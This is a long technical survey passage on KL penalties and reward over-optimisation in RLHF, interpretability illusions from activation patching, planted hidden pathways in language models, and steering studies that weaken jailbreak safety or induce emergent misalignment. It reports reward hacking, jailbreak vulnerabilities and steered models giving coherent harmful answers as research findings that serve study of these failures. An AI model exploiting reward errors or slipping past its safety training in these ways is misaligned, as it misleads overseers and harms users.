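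Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the last result is a problem even if the reward is perfect, because an unpenalised model should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and argue that this is why penalised models keep the original's fluency and variety.

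However, the penalty only partly protects variety. If the original model splits its probability equally between two good answers and training eliminates one, KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 0.69, while the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) found this asymmetry in practice. A larger β sharply reduced the penalised divergence, but the reverse divergence, which reflects lost answers, fell much more slowly. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged every change, including useful ones.

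The formula also never reduces a probability to zero. An answer that is a billion times less likely than another under the original model becomes equally likely if its score is 20.7β higher. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and scaled scores to a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage of about two standard deviations would be enough. The original model's bad answers also remain possible, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, near the optimum, making them rarer must lower the combined score.

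### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, and training a language model heavily to maximise its score eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this on GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

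They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and returns to its starting level at 25. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

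These curves support keeping a model near its original, but they don't show that an explicit penalty is the best way to do so. At a given distance from the original, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did to reach similar scores, so a safe distance for one method may be wrong for another.

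Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the language model on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score.

How far a model can safely move should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified case in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they proved that the average gain is at most

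σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, 600 comparisons justify a budget of about 7 nats and 300,000 justify about 13. Five hundred times as much data therefore doesn't even double the budget.

Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M) (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although plain log M fitted almost as well. The tests only covered selecting or reweighting answers sampled from the original model, so the result still needs testing on models changed by training.

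*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the penalty did not reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's errors instead of writing better answers. The experiment used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to score well with an LLM judge that answered without reasoning first. According to a stronger judge, reward hacking was similar at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1.

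### When a tiny divergence hides a large failure

KL divergence averages over everything a model writes, so it can miss a rare but extreme change. Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at one million. Training raises its probability to 0.001 and scales the others down slightly. The divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.013 nats

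but the average reward rises by 1,000. For the penalty to cancel this gain, β would have to be about 78,000. The other 999 answers in a thousand would look the same as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when this can happen without limit. The condition is that the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

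e^(cx) × P(score > x) → ∞ for every c > 0

In that case, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, such a model is no better than the original.

The proof raises the total probability of scores above some threshold t to, say, 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score, whatever t is. The table gives the resulting penalty for two kinds of tail.

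| Chance of a score above t | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−t), light-tailed | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| t^(−3), heavy-tailed | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

With the light tail, more extreme answers are so rare that using them saves nothing. With the heavy tail, the cost falls towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best penalised model can reach any level of quality as β shrinks. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. For example, if a reward model makes light-tailed errors only on mediocre answers, selecting for extreme scores can still pick out mediocre answers that it overrates. Such dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even if their reward models had light tails.

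The available evidence suggests that real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did most scores for random strings of tokens. Because sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for strings that the larger reward model overrated. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that making it 1% of the output would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The overrating was far smaller than the million-point error in the example. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and other rewards, such as trading profits, are known to be heavy-tailed.

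An extreme error in the reward affects training only if the model writes an answer that triggers it. Ziegler and colleagues' models wrote about two million answers during training, so the chance of producing a particular one-in-a-billion answer would be around 0.2%. A series of similar answers with rising scores could make that answer easier to reach. A simpler protection is to cap the reward at 1, for example, so that no answer can receive a million points by mistake.

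### Penalties that notice rare answers

One alternative is to measure distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π − π₀)² / π₀

In the million-point example, the worthless answer alone adds 0.001²/10⁻⁹, or about 1,000, to the χ² divergence, compared with 0.013 nats of KL divergence. The average of any score can change by at most √χ² times the score's standard deviation under the original model. If all other scores are near zero, that standard deviation is about 32, so the limit is √1,000 × 32, or roughly 1,000 points, which is what the model gained. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, χ² no longer limits the change.

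In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used χ² divergence to guarantee improvement in the true reward. They assume that the proxy score and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the original model. If the score's standard deviation is σ, the part unrelated to the true reward has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²). The true reward must rise if the score rises by more than σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ². With σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, for example, any gain in score above 0.3 guarantees a gain in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives σ√(1 − ρ²) as the factor for the strength of the penalty. Estimating ρ is difficult because nobody observes the true reward directly.

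They also apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. In their test environments for reward hacking, this gave a higher true reward than penalising only differences in the agent's choices within each situation, and χ² divergence often did better than KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues' argument about heavy tails also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so the type of divergence still matters for that problem.

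Jessica Taylor proposed a different solution, quantilization, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced for a 2016 workshop. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its example was an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the original model's ordinary outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

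expected cost ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected cost

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to at most one in ten million, so that answer's false score adds at most 0.1 to the average reward. Yet the quantilizer's KL divergence from the original model is about 4.6 nats, around 350 times that of the model that gained 1,000 points. A large change that limits how many times more likely any answer can become can therefore be safer than a tiny change concentrated on one answer. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since choosing among n samples makes no answer more than n times as likely.

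The bound assumes that the original model's expected harm is low. If one in 100,000 of its answers is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce a disaster once in 1,000 answers. The bound also doesn't allow good outputs to offset harmful ones. If half of all outputs do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good, the original model's average harm is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only harmful outputs. The harm an output does must also not depend on how the system chose it. Finally, the limit on how much more likely an output can become applies only to the unit the quantilizer samples, such as a single token. Taking the top 1% of tokens at each of 100 steps could make a complete answer up to 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

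### Whether developers still use the penalty

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason, where a program can often check the answer and the reward depends only on whether it is correct. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and says it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Mistral also removed the penalty when training the reasoning model described in *Magistral* (2025). DeepSeek kept a penalty but varied its strength by subject, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers update the reference model during training, so the penalty limits how far the model has moved recently rather than its total distance from the original.

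The penalty is still typical in RLHF, where the reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar text. Even without the penalty, common training algorithms restrict how much each update can change the model.

The penalty's effect on ability depends on what researchers measure. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty when training a small Qwen model changed average mathematics accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%. *APO* (2025) trained a model that processes both images and text. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster at first but later declined, and it did worse on general tests, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where a model's reward was its own confidence, a penalty weight (β) of 0.005 slowed the collapse into overconfident, uniform answers but did not prevent it.

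None of these scores measures whether the text is still easy to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested one aspect of readability with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights. They trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a β of either 0 or 0.04 and varying penalties for length. Each sentence had two correct versions, usually one shorter than the other, such as with or without an optional "that". People choose between them according to context.

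Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. With the KL penalty, the preference for short forms grew more gradually. With neither penalty, long and short forms earned the same reward and nothing kept the model near the mix that people use, so the share of short forms ranged from 0% to 100% across training runs. The sentences were still correct, but the researchers did not test how easily people could read them.

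Clark and colleagues also found that nine recent commercial and open models used more rare word combinations than people do, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally describe living things. Both features can make text harder to process. The researchers suspect that training for correct, concise answers is partly responsible, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty because the models differ in many other ways. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of such features, so newer models aren't always harder to read.

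Developers can also fix poor readability directly. In early experiments, Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in otherwise coherent reasoning. *Magistral* doesn't attribute this to the lack of a KL penalty. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This largely stopped the mixing without harming performance on reasoning tasks.

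## Benchmarks that test whether distance predicts failure

Developers who penalise KL divergence, or who pull edited activations back towards natural ones, expect distance to predict failure. Testing that expectation requires edits already known to have failed. The clearest cases come from interpretability research, where researchers edit activations to learn how a model produces its answers. Their basic tool, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. A patch can mislead them by producing the expected answer through a computation the model never performs on ordinary text.

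### How natural parts make an unnatural whole

Grant and colleagues proved that patching can produce an activation outside the natural range even when every copied number comes from a natural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of about 1.41 from the centre.

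Nearly every other shape has the same problem. To contain the result of every swap, a region must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes does. Many swaps stay inside other convex regions, but patching every possible pair would eventually produce an activation outside. Testing whether an edited activation stays inside a region is still more lenient than testing whether some prompt produces exactly that activation. Steered activations almost never pass the stricter test.

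Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones in Llama-based models. One method adds the difference between two average activations, and another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to copy from one activation to another so that the model's answer changes as intended. The measure was earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from a sample of natural activations than a second natural sample was, though such methods often change the answer as intended.

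### Harmless and pernicious departures

Harmless departures include any change in the null space of the next weight matrix, meaning a change that the matrix turns into zero. Take a matrix W with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1):

W(2, 1, 4) = (2 + 1, 4) = (3, 4)

W(7, −4, 4) = (7 − 4, 4) = (3, 4)

The change of (5, −5, 0) never reaches the next layer. A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number, so that changing it from 0.5 to 3 makes no difference. Later layers may also undo the departure. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) argues that natural activations lie in separate basins, that later layers pull a disturbed activation back into a basin, and that steering works by moving the activation to a different basin.

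Whether a departure is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the matrix example, the edit changed the numbers being added but not their sum, so it could mislead someone studying individual neurons.

Grant and colleagues illustrate a pernicious departure with a small network that classifies activations as A or B. One of its three units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. Subtracting B's average from A's gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to B's first activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network answers A whenever its units have a positive total, so the edit works as intended, but only through a unit that neither class normally uses. Adding the same vector to B's second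 activation also produces A, but through a unit that natural A inputs do use, so the answer alone does not show which kind of unit produced it.

The unwanted activity can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation still produces A when a signal from elsewhere in the context is weak, but at a strength of 0.9 the signal makes the edited network choose a third class. The same signal would not affect an unedited network. An edit can therefore pass every test on one set of prompts and fail on others.

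To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the properties the edit is meant to produce. In a language model with seven billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the edit less accurate. In a small classifier trained on artificial data, using this term alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

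Grant and colleagues then trained edits on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. Accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. This is direct evidence that distance can predict failure, but only in a small network. The runs also used different training objectives, which might have affected distance and accuracy separately. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out.

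### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already raised the possibility that an intervention could produce the right answer through an unused pathway. The paper studied patches that copy an activation's position along a single direction. It showed that such a direction can combine a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but does not vary on natural inputs. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

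In the paper's simplest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the diagonal between the first two values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the intended answer, but it depends on the second value, which is zero for every natural input.

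They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in one layer's MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

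| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect largely depended on the disconnected part and vanished when Makelov and colleagues patched the whole activation. In the residual stream, the effect held up under both checks, so they consider that direction genuine. They expect misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two parts of a model that pass information through the residual stream. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

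In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-value network, the third value carries the input to the output, so its direction should pass. But that direction has a component in the null space of the output weights. Removing that component reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, which leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect.

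Wu and colleagues agreed that the geometry is common but saw it as a feature of how networks spread information across neurons, not as an illusion. They also considered the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. In an experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might not work for other facts. Makelov and colleagues had defended the low success rate by arguing that several components can share a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference halfway still matters.

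The whole-activation results may not establish what the MLP does either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the measured effect of patching a component includes its interactions with other components. On the same GPT-2 task, components that matter only in certain combinations could seem to have no effect or too large a one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace much of the problem to how researchers train DAS. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so they used its effect as a baseline for what the network itself produces. They tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. Just before the output, directions trained with the usual objective had larger effects than the baseline on almost all tasks. In one task with a small Qwen model, the effect was three times the baseline. Most of the excess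 disappeared when they trained DAS to match the baseline instead of rewarding larger effects.

The geometry of these patches also helps explain why distance can fail to reveal a dormant pathway. Copying along a direction always puts the edited activation on a sphere whose diameter joins the two natural activations, so its distance from the nearer one is at most about 71% of the gap between them. The swap on the disc reaches this maximum, since the two original points are 1.41 apart and the new point is 1 from each. A patch can therefore switch on a dormant pathway without moving further from natural activations than those two activations are from each other.

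### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain which successful edits used the wrong mechanism. To create cases where this was known, Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion weights), and a Qwen model (7 billion). The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king.

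A planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP after the edited layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4 and b is 4.2, the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. An edit that raises u·x to 5 makes it output 0.8, which can push the model towards one of the answers. The model's unedited behaviour on the benchmark does not change.

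They planted 24 such units at a time and connected them in four ways. Some wrote directly to the model's output, some drove one existing neuron, and some drove a group of 64. The hardest to detect spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron's value within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

They made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. These included copying whole activations, adding differences of means at strengths of up to 5, and several versions of DAS. For each intervention, they compared the answers given with the planted pathways on and off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

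### Wrong-mechanism successes can be closer to natural activations

Liu and Chen evaluated each measure by AUROC, which here is the chance that the measure gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

Local-PCA distance is how far the edited activation lies from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. On the gender task, this measure and nearest-neighbour distance both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance scored inconsistently, from 0.28 to 0.82.

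Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. The result depends on looking only at successful edits. When they included failed edits and tested whether planted pathways had supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance therefore gives some warning that an edit has triggered unusual activity, but it is a poor check on an edit that seems to have worked.

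Distance measures can also flag harmless edits. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the edits that depended on planted pathways. At those thresholds, the three distance measures flagged 93% to 100% of harmless null-space changes.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models that already uses distance to screen patches. The library flags patched activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2, and labels a flagged departure pernicious if patching changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. This rule would miss a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism while staying close to natural activations. It could also label a genuinely successful patch pernicious if the patch had to move activations far, because a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect on the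 output.

### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the layers after the edit. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the edited run while holding every neuron within its range. The score is

(preference before clamping − preference after clamping) / typical natural preference

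with negative values set to zero. Suppose the model typically prefers its answer by 4 points of log-odds. If an edited model prefers "she" by 5 points and clamping reduces this to 1, the score is 1. The decision has lost as much support as a typical natural decision has in total. A harmless change in the null space scores zero because the later neurons never change.

The table gives AUROC scores for successful edits on the gender task. Visible pathways push at least some neurons outside their natural range. Each range of scores covers the three types of visible pathway. The last column gives scores for a variant that moves later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping them.

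| Model | Visible: nearest neighbour | Visible: clamping | In range: nearest neighbour | In range: clamping | In range: variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

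The high scores for visible pathways are unsurprising, because these pathways push neurons outside their usual range and the test looks for such neurons. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are more informative, and clamping often failed to detect them. The variant helped on both Pythia models and scored 0.85 for Qwen on the grammar task, but it did not reliably detect in-range pathways on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some scores by up to 0.21, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

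Training often found planted pathways when they were available. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on visible pathways. On the grammar task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a high success rate is weak evidence about a model's natural mechanism.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for moving later MLP activations away from those that naturally accompany the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Keeping activity natural can therefore redirect an edit to the model's own mechanism, provided that the edit can reach it. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from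 the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still used visible planted pathways.

### How often unmodified models show the problem

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted successes that scored above 1, which means that unusual later activity supplied more support than a typical natural decision has. The share of these successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS.

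They also tried to provoke failures by barring DAS from the most obvious directions. In the larger Pythia model, they blocked the direction of greatest variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found. This still left 2,232 successes, none of which scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information widely.

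Qwen was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scoring above 1 when the same directions were blocked. Distance was informative here because, by the local-PCA measure, these edits were 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations than whole-activation patches at the same point. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong without planted pathways. Later layers can also compensate when neurons are clamped, which makes the score less reliable.

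The problem may be more common than the low rates elsewhere suggest. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss pathways through attention or at earlier tokens. The dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues therefore remains unresolved for pathways that leave every neuron within its usual range.

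The benchmark is indirect evidence about output quality. Its pathways are artificial, its answers are single words, and its labels describe how the model reached an answer. "He" and "she" are both fluent, so an edit that produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism need not damage the text, while one that uses the right mechanism could still damage the sentences that follow. The results weaken the claim that a natural-looking edit is enough for good behaviour, because an activation can look ordinary at the edit and still cause unusual activity later. A correction at one layer, such as Luo and colleagues' diffusion model, could miss this later activity. The results do not refute the claim that unnatural activations make writing worse.

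*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines failures of steering itself, in three model families without planted pathways. Only 10% to 27% of failures fell in a group that typically showed unusual distance from the average activation and high sensitivity to small disturbances. A larger group, 30% to 90% depending on the family, failed because the model did not seem to represent the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 35% matched successful cases on every feature measured, with the correct token ranked second to fifth. A distance threshold would probably miss most of these failures. They too concern whether the model chose the intended token, not how well it wrote.

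## Fluent text, poor behaviour: studies and case reports

Liu and Chen's benchmark could not show whether edits that stay in distribution also lead to good behaviour in conversation. Studies have found many edited models that write well but behave badly. Most of these studies checked only the text, not whether the activations had stayed in their natural range.

### Steering against needless refusals

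Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests, but they often also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models to reduce this over-refusal and measured what else changed.

The paper uses "specificity" to mean how well steering preserves behaviour it isn't meant to change, and divides it into three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target, which here means refusing requests that really are harmful. Robust specificity covers whether the model still refuses those requests when they are presented as jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training.

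The table gives their results for partial orthogonalization, a method meant to preserve justified refusals. The method finds one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, removes the overlap from the first, and deletes what remains of that direction from the model's activations. Each cell gives the score before and after steering. Safety is 100 minus a harmfulness score from a separate classifier.

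| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | General knowledge (%) | Perplexity | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 3.84 → 4.01 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen, 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 3.78 → 4.45 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama, 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 3.92 → 3.90 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma, 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 7.27 → 7.51 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

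All five methods made all four models less safe against jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 points. Most methods preserved safety on plain requests, so a developer who skipped the jailbreak test would conclude that the edit had worked. One method, though, lowered safety on plain requests by 10 points in the larger Llama model.

Of the five edits, the one that damaged the text most caused the smallest loss of safety. A vector trained directly on compliant answers lowered the Qwen model's general-knowledge score by 29 points and raised its perplexity from 3.78 to about 16, but safety against jailbreaks fell by only 5 points. The vector also did little to reduce over-refusal, so it may have been a poor edit. Even so, ranking the edits by fluency would have made this one look the most dangerous.

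To explain the loss of safety, Goyal and Daumé III plotted the Qwen model's natural activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to those for harmless requests than activations for plain harmful requests did. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests can therefore also make it more likely to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak. This explanation holds even if every activation stays within its natural range.

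But the study did not test whether the edited activations stayed in that range. The evidence that the edit preserved quality comes from two ability tests and from perplexity on answers to ordinary instructions, and repetitive text can lower perplexity. The "distribution shift" that Goyal and Daumé III discuss is a change in the prompts. Their results show that the usual quality checks can miss a serious loss of safety, but they do not show that an in-distribution edit can cause one.

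### Vectors for harmless traits

Steering against over-refusal acts on refusal directly, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, also changed how often models gave harmful answers. The researchers tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually under 15 points for plain requests, but increases often exceeded 30 points when the researchers added simple jailbreaks.

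A vector's direction predicted its effect on safety better than the meaning of its trait did. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems, for instance, made models safer. Subtracting a model's average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction. Harmful answers became rarer with vectors that pointed partly along this direction and more common with vectors that pointed partly against it. Under one type of jailbreak, this overlap accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models. In the largest model, each extra 0.1 of cosine similarity was associated with about 19 points fewer harmful answers per unit of steering strength. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

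Reversing a steering vector changes the direction of the push but not its size, which helps test which matters more. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards and away from corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the rate of harmful answers under one automated attack rose by 19.6 points when they steered towards the traits and fell by 17.1 when they steered away. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, the rate rose in both cases, by 29.9 points towards the traits and 23.6 away. The Qwen result suggests that direction matters more, while the Llama result looks more like general disturbance. Li and Kasneci did not measure how far the steered activations were from natural ones.

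The evidence about fluency is also limited. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used a judge that put incomprehensible answers in a separate category from harmful ones. The harmful answers were therefore at least readable, but the judge did not grade how fluent they were.

### Steering that makes conduct worse across many subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether steering could do the same. They averaged the shift in activations that such fine-tuning causes, then added it to the original model's activations.

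They counted an answer only if it was harmful and an LLM judge scored its coherence above 50 out of 100. Across six models, steered versions gave such answers to between 11% and 58% of requests in one benchmark and between 15% and 62% in another. No unsteered model exceeded 5%. In every model, the steered version gave more of these answers than the fine-tuned version that supplied the vector. The exact rates are uncertain, since two tests of the largest Qwen3.5 model with apparently the same settings gave 23% and 34%.

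In a separate test on this model, Cao and colleagues varied the steering strength over 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 1, every answer was coherent, with an average coherence score of 94, and only one was harmful. At 2.5, 117 answers were both coherent and harmful. At 3, average coherence fell to 26, and 40 of the 63 answers that were still coherent were harmful. At 5, average coherence was 4, and no answer was both coherent and harmful because the model was no longer writing meaningful answers.

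A model can therefore behave badly at a lower intervention strength than the one that ruins most of its text. A developer who raises the strength until the writing deteriorates, then lowers it slightly, could end up with a model that writes readable text but still behaves badly.

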